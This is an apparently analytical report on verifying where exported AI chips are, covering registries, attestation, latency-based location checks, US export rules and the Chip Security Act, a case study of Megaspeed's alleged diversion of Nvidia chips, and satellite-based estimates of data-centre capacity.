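Resale is the most obvious weak point in tracing chips. The distributor knows its customer, but that customer can sell to a broker, who can sell to someone else, and none of them has to tell Nvidia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a trail that crosses many companies and countries and that BIS has too few resources to follow.

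Leasing causes a different problem, because the chips can move without changing owner. A finance company that leases out 2,500 servers may correctly record that it still owns all of them even though the customer has shipped 500 to another country. The finance company has some reason to check, since the servers are its security, but it may be satisfied as long as the customer pays the rent.

Repairs change which chips a server contains. If a board fails, the operator sends it back and receives one with a different serial number, so somebody has to record both numbers. Technicians also move working boards between servers. An auditor who reads only a server's outside label could therefore miss that someone has replaced everything valuable inside.

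A dishonest operator might find it even easier to hide sales by claiming that chips were scrapped. It could declare 200 working chips faulty, get a certificate of destruction from a complicit recycler and sell the chips abroad. The certificate would be much better evidence if the recycler had to record each chip's identifier and destroy the chip in front of an independent witness.

### Chain of custody and chip registries

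A chain of custody is a continuous record of who held an item, when they received it and whom they passed it to. Both parties should confirm each transfer, because a seller can invent a buyer if only the seller reports.

A chip registry would hold these records in one database. Each entry would need the chip's identifier and model, its legal owner, the operator, the site, the current end user and the date of the last change. A seller would open a transfer in the registry and the buyer would close it on delivery. The authority could investigate any transfer that stayed open for more than, say, 30 days.

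No registry covers AI chips worldwide. In a report on an early US proposal for location tracking, TechSpot noted that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lacked information about where exported chips were. BIS receives licence applications and some inventories, but these cover only particular exports and sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart (2024), argues for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a hidden site need not be large. The chip supply chain is also narrow enough for a government to monitor, whereas a warehouse with a big power connection could be anywhere. They propose establishing where each chip is at one point in time, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keeping it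 under observation.

The argument is persuasive for new chips from a handful of makers, but it depends on every important maker taking part. A registry of Nvidia's chips would not show how many chips a Chinese company had designed and made in China.

### Reconciling a declaration with sales records

With sales records, an authority can work out how many chips a site ought to have:

Expected chips = opening stock + deliveries − documented removals

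Suppose the operator of the hypothetical site started with no H100s and now declares 10,000. The sellers' records show deliveries of 10,400. A recycler confirms that it destroyed 60, and a company in Thailand confirms that it bought 240. The site should therefore have 10,100, and the operator has to explain what happened to the other 100.

The authority should then look for the 240 chips in the Thai company's declaration. If it lists only 200, 40 chips are still unaccounted for, but the discrepancy is now in another country. A registry therefore works much better if several governments share it, or at least answer each other's questions.

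Totals can also match even when chips have been swapped. An operator might send 1,000 of its H100s abroad, buy 1,000 others from an undocumented source, and still have 10,000 in the hall. The authority would notice the swap only by comparing the chips' identifiers. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the listed chips are physically present.

Nvidia's sales records may stop at the server maker or the distributor. To follow the chips to a site, the authority would also need those companies' records, and might have to get them in confidence from three or four countries. A seller that took part in the diversion would be a worse problem, because its records would support the false declaration. The authority could still compare the seller's records with what the packager shipped to the server maker and what the carrier delivered.

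### Chips sold before a registry begins

Nvidia began selling H100s in 2022. Anyone starting a registry now would have to find several years' worth of chips, some of which have passed through companies that no longer exist.

An authority could require current owners to register their older chips and offer to overlook late paperwork. Honest operators would probably comply. The authority could also ask chipmakers to refuse repairs and software updates for unregistered chips, which would put some pressure on other owners to register. But owners of smuggled chips already expect to manage without official support, so those chips, which matter most, would be the least likely to be registered.

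The authority could at least estimate how many were missing. If sellers had shipped 100,000 older H100s to a country and owners registered 80,000, up to 20,000 would be unaccounted for. The estimate by Heim and colleagues implies that 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about nine months. That is too much computing to ignore, although it will matter less as chips improve. 20,000 H100s have about as much TPP as 2,300 Rubin GPUs.

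### US checks on foundries and packagers

A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips could design its own and order them from a foreign foundry through a front company. It would only have to convince the foundry that the chips were too weak to need an export licence.

Until 2025, one of the main warning signs that a chip might exceed the US Bureau of Industry and Security's performance limits was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau (2025) concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed those limits. A customer could also order silicon with just under 50 billion transistors and pay a separate packager to build it into a more powerful product that the foundry might never see. Even if the foundry did see the product, its contract could forbid it from analysing the customer's design file, and working out a chip's speed from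 that file is hard anyway.

BIS therefore shifted the burden of proof to foundries and packagers. Since 31 January 2025, they have needed a licence to ship certain advanced chips to any country, unless they can show that an exception applies. The exceptions rely on companies whose statements BIS is more willing to accept. These are the approved designers and approved packagers that BIS lists, and "authorised" designers that have not yet gone through the full approval process.

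To be authorised, a designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or certain other trusted places, and neither it nor its ultimate parent may be based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. It must also give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Under the rule as published, designers have had to apply for full approval since 13 April 2026, and a designer's authorised status ends 180 days after it applies. A company that applied on the first day would have needed BIS's approval by 10 October.

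The rule relies mainly on facts the companies can check. A foundry knows which generation of manufacturing process it used, and can ask the packager how many transistors are in the finished product. The rule should therefore make it harder to produce unlawful chips at a reputable foundry. It does much less to stop someone smuggling a lawful chip after the sale, because foundries and packagers have no reason to track a chip that far.

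### The laboratory test for chips going to China

The January 2026 rule that eased some chip exports to China and Macau also requires an independent laboratory to test a sample of its own choosing from every shipment before export. The test is meant to catch exporters who understate their chips' performance, just as the earlier rule on foundries is meant to catch designers who do so.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the laboratory to be headquartered in the United States and to do the testing there. The laboratory may not have a stake in any party to the sale, or be controlled by a company from Macau or from a country under an arms embargo. If the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated, the exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS before shipping. The easier policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must first be shipped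 there to qualify.

BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, which gives laboratories a strong incentive to be careful even though exporters pay their fees. If a laboratory loses its qualification, the exporter loses access to the easier policy until it finds another laboratory.

The exporter must also show that the total TPP of a chip model sent to China and Macau is no more than half of the total it has shipped to customers in the United States. If it had sold 100,000 of a model to American customers, it could send up to 50,000 to China and Macau. The laboratory does not check this, so BIS would have to compare the exporter's sales figures with its previous licences.

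A certificate shows what kind of chips were in a batch on the day of the test. The rule does not require the laboratory to seal the crates or list every chip's identifier, so the certificate would be of limited use to an auditor who found one of the chips two years later. Adding a list of identifiers would cost little and give a registry its first entry for each exported chip.

### A signed reply from the chip

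Paper records show where a chip should be. The chip itself can also provide evidence through attestation, in which it uses a secret key to sign a statement about its identity or state.

The maker places a different private key in each chip during production and keeps the matching public key. To check a chip, a verifier sends it a long random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the verifier uses the public key to confirm the signature. Because the number is new each time, the operator cannot reuse an old reply.

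A valid reply proves that a device holding that private key was switched on and received the challenge. If nobody has copied the key, that device is the genuine chip. The reply can also include a fingerprint of the chip's firmware, the basic software that controls it, so the verifier can tell whether someone has altered the firmware.

The signature doesn't reveal who owns the chip, who is using it or which building it is in. Counting signatures also gives only a minimum. If 10,000 different chips at the hypothetical site reply, the operator has access to at least 10,000, but it could keep another 4,000 in the same hall disconnected during the check. Attestation is therefore good for finding missing chips but poor for finding extra ones, unless sales records show that the operator should have 14,000.

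A missing response is also ambiguous, because the chip may have been smuggled to Shenzhen or may be broken, switched off or in a crate. If 1% of a site's chips are out of service at any time, 100 of the 10,000 would not respond, and an operator could hide a small theft among them. The verifier would need to follow up on chips that don't respond for weeks.

Scher and Thiergart identify protecting the private key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. They also warn that existing hardware may need better protection against tampering, particularly if the opponent is a government. A smuggler with a few hundred chips is a much weaker opponent and might find it cheaper to buy chips elsewhere than to break into each one.

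### Measuring distance by signal delay

Attestation becomes a location check when the verifier times the reply. The verifier sends its challenge from a landmark server, a trusted computer whose position it knows. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back:

Maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

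If the reply takes 1 millisecond, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign.

Suppose the 10,000-chip site is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark server is in nearby Singapore. A reply by fibre in 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. Radio signals are faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, but a reply would still take at least 17 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen however the operator has connected the chip.

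A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Johor behind a congested network. An operator can always add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. A relay in Johor that passed the challenges on to a chip in China would not help the operator, because the signal would still have to travel to China and back. The relay would work only if it held a copy of the chip's key and could sign the replies itself.

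The verifier can narrow down the location by combining measurements from several landmark servers, since the chip must be within range of all of them. TechSpot quotes the former engineer Tim Fist as saying that the method would work at the level of countries. That may be enough to show that a chip has not gone to China, but not that it is in the declared hall, because moving it to a competitor's data centre a few streets away would barely change the delay.

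Avellar includes delay checks in a set of measures that governments could introduce in about a year, mostly with existing technology. The checks cost little and give nearly immediate results, but they provide little information about chips in transit or storage. Video inspections can provide some of the missing information, although an operator could stage them or fake the footage with AI. On-site visits are more reliable but expensive. Avellar suggests running the delay checks routinely and sending inspectors, or asking for video, when something looks wrong.

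BIS, the exporter or an independent auditor could run these checks. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar expects that BIS would still be short of resources. She therefore favours methods that use private companies, perhaps including auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet. Exporters could start soonest, but they may not want to discover that a large customer has broken the rules. Independent auditors seem better suited to routine checks, as long as the operator cannot choose the most lenient one.

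### Trials and Nvidia's own software

The basic method already works on existing chips. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports a demonstration of delay-based checks on Nvidia H100s. Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses a similar method to track its own AI chips across its data centres, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

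Neither fully tests a system against smugglers. Alphabet controls both the chips and the buildings, so it doesn't have to worry about a hostile operator. A more informative trial would give a hostile team a few dozen chips, ask it to move some abroad without triggering an alarm, and publish how often it succeeded and how many honest sites got false alarms.

Nvidia announced its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers who install it on their machines can see how their chips are performing at different sites. According to Parameter, the tool is voluntary and converts network data and system information into a location on a map. Internet addresses are much easier to fake than signal delays, because an operator can route its traffic through another country. The tool should help an honest company find its chips, but a smuggler could choose not to install it.

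Nvidia's public objections have mainly been to outside control of its chips. In August 2025 it argued that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, because hackers could exploit them. This is a strong argument against a feature that lets an outsider switch off a data centre, but a weaker one against having a chip send a signed reply to a timing test. Any software that accepts messages from outside still needs careful design.

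The industry has also questioned whether location checks would work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed US requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the requirements, said Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it. Foster acknowledged that they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

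The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the requirements, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". It also criticises trade associations for wanting the system proven at a global scale before any mandate, since nobody is likely to deploy it globally unless required to. The associations reasonably object that a laboratory demonstration is not enough, but BIS could start with a few large exports to high-risk countries and expand the programme if the false-alarm rate was tolerable.

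### The Chip Security Act

These requirements come from the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records that a House committee voted 42 to 0 in favour of the Act. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill.

Supporters of a bill requiring companies to track their chips were close to passing it in early December 2026. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December to include it and two other chip bills in the defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The defence bill's text, released on 8 December, contained new chip-tracking requirements. The bill was not yet law, but the House could vote on it that week, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China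 chip restrictions*.

A version from June shows how the tracking could work, though negotiators may since have changed the details. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would require each exported AI chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it. The Commerce Department could accept:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
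- periodic statements from a US company, or another that the department trusts, that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks using a trusted landmark server
- another method that gives significant confidence.

The amendment calls the company statements "attestations", but they are declarations with no signature from a chip. They would be acceptable only from companies that keep continuous control of the chips, including repair and disposal. A large American cloud company could probably meet that condition in its own halls, but would find it harder in a colocation site where the landlord's staff can reach the machines.

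The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and require designers, sellers, distributors and others to supply the information. This would come close to the registry described above. The department could demand reports whenever a mechanism failed to confirm a chip's location, after allowing reasonable time for repairs.

Huizenga's text addresses some of the industry's objections. The department could not use it to require kill switches, features that restrict where a chip works, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The department could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

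The largest gap is that the requirements would not apply to chips in the United States. A smuggler could buy servers in Texas that might have no tracking mechanism, mislabel them and ship them to China. Requiring American sellers to record the identifiers of chips in large orders would help investigators trace smuggled chips back to the first buyer, without tracking where lawful American owners keep theirs.

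The slow timetable is another weakness. If the President signed the June version at the end of 2026, the department would have until late July 2027 to report on possible mechanisms and until the end of that year to require them. After its first review, it would have until the end of 2030 to impose stronger ones. Meanwhile, exporters would keep adding to the stock of untracked chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the deadlines and points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator could prepare for them. The department could fix both problems itself by acting before the deadlines and requiring short-notice visits.

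In July, China's government called the three chip bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Foster plans to go further with a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Smugglers would find this control much harder to ignore, but it would also revive Nvidia's objection to kill switches, since a fault in the licensing system might stop lawful data centres from working.

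### Tampering and distrusted suppliers

A chip can come from the right factory through lawful sellers and still be unsafe. Someone could alter its firmware in a warehouse, or fit a server with a network card that sends data to a foreign government. Governments also worry about components from suppliers that a hostile state could pressure. In June 2026 a US House committee approved an amendment to keep Chinese components out of data centres on American military bases, according to *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components* (Quesada, 2026).

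Tracing usually starts with component lists. A hardware list names the parts in a server and their makers, and a software list names the programs and libraries in its firmware. If researchers find a flaw in one controller, an operator with good lists can quickly find every server that uses it. The lists have to include suppliers' suppliers, because a cooling unit from a familiar company might contain a radio module from one that the government distrusts.

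A parts list is still only the supplier's claim, so an auditor could take apart a few machines from each delivery to compare their parts with the list, and check the firmware's fingerprint against the maker's published value. Numbered seals and photographs taken at the factory would help show whether anyone had opened a machine in transit. Replacement boards need the same checks, because they may come through a different supplier long after the original inspection.

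Power and cooling controls deserve close scrutiny despite their low price, because AI racks can overheat soon after the coolant stops. The auditor should list every controller that accepts remote commands, find out which vendors have accounts on it, and check that the operator approves each update. During planned maintenance, the operator could disconnect the vendors' remote access to confirm that the cooling works without it.

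These precautions can conflict with location checks. A secure site may forbid its machines to contact outside servers, and its operator would have good reason to hesitate to make an exception for a landmark server. One compromise is to put a sealed landmark server inside the building and let inspectors verify its position and collect its records. The chips could then answer challenges over the local network, without an internet connection.

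## What did the Megaspeed case show about checks on owners and chips?

Investigators in four countries have tried to find out who controls Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, and where its chips are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts Megaspeed's purchases since 2023 at more than 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, nearly 14 times the number declared for the hypothetical site. US investigators want to know whether Megaspeed sent some of them to China. The company says it has obeyed the law, and by 1 December 2026 no authority had established an export-control violation.

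### Megaspeed's owners on paper

Most of what the public knows about Megaspeed's owners comes from journalists who searched company registers. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, used Singapore's register to trace the company back to 7Road International, which began in 2015. Bloomberg has described Megaspeed as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. The company took its present name in March 2023, the same month Huang Le Limited became its owner. Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, was managing director from that month until November, when Swiftdata, a new Singapore company, became the sole owner.

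The US licence requirement for sales to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent also dates from November 2023, though the timing may be a coincidence. A seller who checked only the address of Megaspeed's parent would have found another Singapore company and no obvious reason to apply for a licence.

The company register did not reliably show who ran Megaspeed. Huang's directorship ended in 2023, yet US and Singaporean authorities both describe her as chief executive in 2025. Megaspeed says she formally left in August 2025. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean whose whereabouts are unclear, is now the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata.

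In *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) found corporate records that connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment through other firms. Past investment doesn't prove present control, so an auditor would need to know whether the state investor had kept any shares, vetoes or financial claims.

Megaspeed's changes of name, owner and director all came before its large orders of 2024 and 2025, so a careful seller could have asked about the changes. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) reports that Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner in November 2023. *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg article published by Free Malaysia Today, reports that Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation. It is unclear which date counts as the creation,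 but four days is too short for a serious ownership audit.

Nvidia describes its dealings with Megaspeed as ordinary commercial activity. Nvidia profited from the sales, so its approval was not independent evidence. Its board is reviewing issues connected with the relationship, after reports of close ties between Nvidia's chief executive and Huang.

### Servers from California and money from Alibaba

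Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 Megaspeed contracts, deposits, loans and other transactions from 2024 and 2025. The transactions total about $13.3 billion, but some overlap and not all are completed deals, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed its largest orders with Aivres Systems, a Californian supplier with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US blacklist. Four of the orders covered 6,516 servers with H100 chips or the similar H200. The servers cost an average of $244,000 each, so they probably held eight chips apiece, which would total about 52,000 GPUs. Another order was for 249 modules of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The modules cost $3.2 million each, so they were probably 72-chip racks, which would add about 18,000 GPUs.

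The Blackwell order is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Reuters could not establish whether Aivres delivered the chips. If it did, Megaspeed got Nvidia chips through a server supplier despite Nvidia's ban on direct sales.

The customer that appears most often is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Some of its agreements closely match Speedmatrix's orders. One is for 2,248 computing modules, the same as the number of H200 servers Speedmatrix ordered. Another adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second), which is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 Blackwell modules. The matches aren't proof, but they suggest that Megaspeed bought much of its hardware for one customer. An auditor who had seen both sets of contracts could have noticed the matches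 in 2025.

If the agreement's figure of 44,820 petaflops refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 717 million TPP, or 60 times the threshold in the US rule of November 2026.

### The arrangement in Johor

The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by YTL, a Malaysian utility and property group. Megaspeed's records for May 2025 list a seven-year, $897 million agreement with YTL DC South for 96 megawatts of capacity. The agreement may cover the same site, but the entry does not name the customer who would use the machines.

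| Role | Company | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | YTL | Internal records and the New York Times |
| Server supplier | Aivres | Internal records |
| Chip owner and operator | Speedmatrix | Malaysia's trade ministry and the New York Times |
| Customer | Alibaba, through Apex | Internal records and the New York Times |
| Secured creditor | Apex | Malaysian company filings |

The last row matters most for an ownership check. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing in South-East Asia, and had taken some of their assets as security. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business. Speedmatrix had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2.2 billion) at the end of 2024.

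Reuters' source said that such prepayments are common in the industry, and they make commercial sense for a customer that wants a supplier to buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware. But the pledge gave Alibaba's subsidiary a claim on chips that it would have needed a licence to buy, and the share register would not have revealed that claim.

YTL called reports linking it to the affair "speculative and unsubstantiated" and denied that its data centres had helped transfer GPUs to Chinese customers, according to The Star's *YTL Power denies links to Nvidia controversy* (2026). That denial does not settle whether Alibaba used chips in Johor remotely, which would not have required moving any GPUs. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

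Renting computing to Alibaba was broadly lawful at the time under BIS's 2009 and 2014 cloud-computing opinions. The Johor arrangement and the alleged shipments to China therefore need separate investigations. If every chip stayed in Johor, Alibaba could have used all of them without any diversion.

### What the checks found

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told lawmakers that US authorities first sought records related to Megaspeed late that year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June and says this was its own choice.

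BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site check at Megaspeed in Singapore the same month and interviewed Huang. In their joint statement, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) do not give a chip count or say whether anything was missing. Speedmatrix's largest leases were in Malaysia, so the agents could question managers and ask for documents during the visit, but they could not have counted servers in Johor.

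The Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation, and Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026.

Indonesian police searched the premises of a Megaspeed subsidiary in early 2026, at the FBI's request. Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, quotes an anonymous senior official as saying that officers found racks but no GPUs. Nobody seemed to have unpacked the racks. The official also alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had continued to China, possibly by private jet.

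The empty racks are much stronger evidence than the rest of this account, but they only suggest that the chips were not in one place on one day. Megaspeed might have installed them elsewhere or never sent them to Indonesia. Unless the servers later moved, the official's claim about most of the hardware is also hard to reconcile with Megaspeed's records, in which the largest orders were for the Malaysian subsidiary. Investigators would need customs records to show that the chips had entered Indonesia.

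Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. The report is evidence that restricted chips reached China, but connecting them to Megaspeed would require matching their serial numbers to the company's purchases.

Malaysia's trade ministry denied on 13 November 2026 that officials' visits to data centres used by Speedmatrix had cleared the company, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026). It described the visits as routine monitoring. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that the ministry was still working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's companies had re-exported any imported chips. If officials had counted the chips during their visits and compared the totals with import records, they would presumably already know.

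Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, as CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports. A full list of serial numbers and locations would still be very useful. But Megaspeed is paying for the census, so investigators should treat the result as a declaration and check it against records from Nvidia, Aivres and customs. China's government has denied both that Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips and that Huang is a spy.

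### The blacklist and the response in South-East Asia

On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, a much lower standard than proof that they had diverted chips. US companies now need a licence to supply any of the seven, and BIS will normally refuse to grant one.

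The listing came about two years after the investigation began. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent indicated that four departments had wanted the listing for months but that the decision lay with Commerce. Until then, a landlord who searched the Entity List for Speedmatrix would have found nothing.

On 24 November, Malaysia's investment agency said it would notify all data-centre operators of the listing and advise them not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. The advisory is not a law, but operators that want more Nvidia chips have good reason to follow it. DayOne, a large data-centre company, has since cut ties with Speedmatrix, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

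An advisory based on a list of names has limits. One of the seven names caused confusion within a day. Liang describes three of the listed companies as Malaysian subsidiaries, but the trade ministry said that only two were in Malaysia and that a third, PT Megaspeed International, was neither an operator nor a tenant there. *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) identifies it as the Indonesian subsidiary. Megaspeed also has an Australian subsidiary that BIS did not list, and the restrictions do not automatically extend to it because the affiliates rule is suspended.

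Evicting a suspected tenant could also make the investigation harder, because the tenant would move its servers and investigators could lose track of them. Malaysia would do better to require the landlord and customs officials to record the serial number of every server before a blacklisted company removes it, and then to confirm where it arrives.

Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, four months before the joint visit. The investigation covers six individuals linked to the company and possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore did not want companies to use it to evade US export controls. Singapore has complained of "limited" help from the United States despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department. The company was registered in Singapore, many of its servers were apparently in Malaysia and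 Nvidia's sales records were in the United States, so no single government could easily have checked all three.

### Which disclosures would have made a difference

An inventory of chips by serial number and site would probably have helped most. If Megaspeed had filed one every six months, as approved data centres had to under the 2024 US programme, BIS could have had a list of its early 2024 deliveries 11 months before US agents visited the company. BIS could have compared the inventory with sales by Nvidia and Aivres and asked Malaysian officials to inspect a few data halls. The same inventory could have cleared Megaspeed if it had kept all its chips where it said they were.

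Power figures from landlords would have been an easy way to test such an inventory. If all 136,000 GPUs were H100s, they would need about 160 megawatts, well above the 96 megawatts in the YTL agreement. Megaspeed had other leases, so the difference isn't suspicious in itself, but BIS could have asked where the remaining chips were running.

Disclosure of Megaspeed's lenders and large prepayments would also have helped by revealing how much Speedmatrix depended on Alibaba and justifying closer checks on the chips and the company's management. But it would not have shown that any chip had left Malaysia.

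A declaration of the registered owner would have changed very little, because Singapore's register already listed Swiftdata, a Singapore company, as Megaspeed's owner. To learn more, the authorities would have had to ask who directed Megaspeed in practice and who had paid for its hardware.

Naming Alibaba as a customer would not have stopped the rental either, because Megaspeed did not need a licence to provide the computing, but it might have persuaded BIS to restrict remote access sooner. Under the November 2026 rule, an operator supplying Alibaba on this scale would need a licence, so the customer's name and the amount of computing now matter as much as the chips' location.

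## How well can computing capacity be estimated from outside the site?

The US agents who visited Megaspeed in Singapore could not count its servers in Malaysia. A government that cannot count a data centre's servers can still estimate its capacity from satellite images, electricity records and permits. These estimates are good enough to compare the world's largest sites, but much weaker for a site with 10,000 chips.

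### From cooling equipment to a chip count

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of a site's cooling equipment indicates how much power its computers can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of large AI sites explains how analysts estimate computing capacity from this equipment. They first look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. They then count the cooling units and the fans on each one, ideally in images with a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel or better. From these measurements, a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products estimates how much heat each unit can remove.

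The next step gives the IT power, meaning the power available to the computers:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The analysts then assume a chip model and work out how many chips that power could run:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each AI server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14 for Nvidia chips, covers the site's other IT equipment. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak 8-bit speed gives the site's capacity, which Epoch AI converts into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same total speed.

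A cooling unit's real capacity could be as much as double or half the model's figure, depending on how fast the fans run, according to TechSpot. In practice, the model's estimates have been closer. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, compared with about 212 calculated from the water flow listed in a permit. Where Epoch AI had another reference figure for a site, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit that reference data, so the match is weak evidence of how it would perform on an unfamiliar site. The same document gives a more cautious figure for IT power, saying an estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

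Analysts also have to identify the equipment correctly. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and so calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Analysts can catch such mistakes by checking other evidence. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six power figures, some from direct reports and others from its models, that ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. It settled on 147.

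Analysts can also estimate capacity from the size of a site's substation, but the substation supplies the whole site, so they have to subtract the power used for cooling and other overheads to get the IT power. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power if a very large cloud company such as Google or Amazon runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. Using 1.2 when the correct ratio is 1.4 would overestimate IT power by about 17%.

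The assumed chip model can matter more than any of this. Epoch AI often has to infer it from what the chip owner was buying about three months before the site opened. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the campus has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by late 2028. Newer chips would nearly triple the capacity per megawatt. An analyst who knew the power exactly but guessed the wrong chip generation could therefore misestimate capacity by a similar factor.

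A government would also need a procedure that different analysts could repeat with the same result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis, a research company, has a similar model but sells it privately. An operator accused of hiding chips could reasonably object to an estimate it couldn't check.

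### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies Epoch AI's method to a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. It estimates that the campus has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because its buildings have far fewer cooling towers on their roofs, which suggests they hold ordinary servers. In the other two zones they found four apparently complete buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Three seemed to be running by August 2026. In one image, water vapour was visible above a cooling tower, and in another, coloured "ghosts" around the fans showed that they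 were turning.

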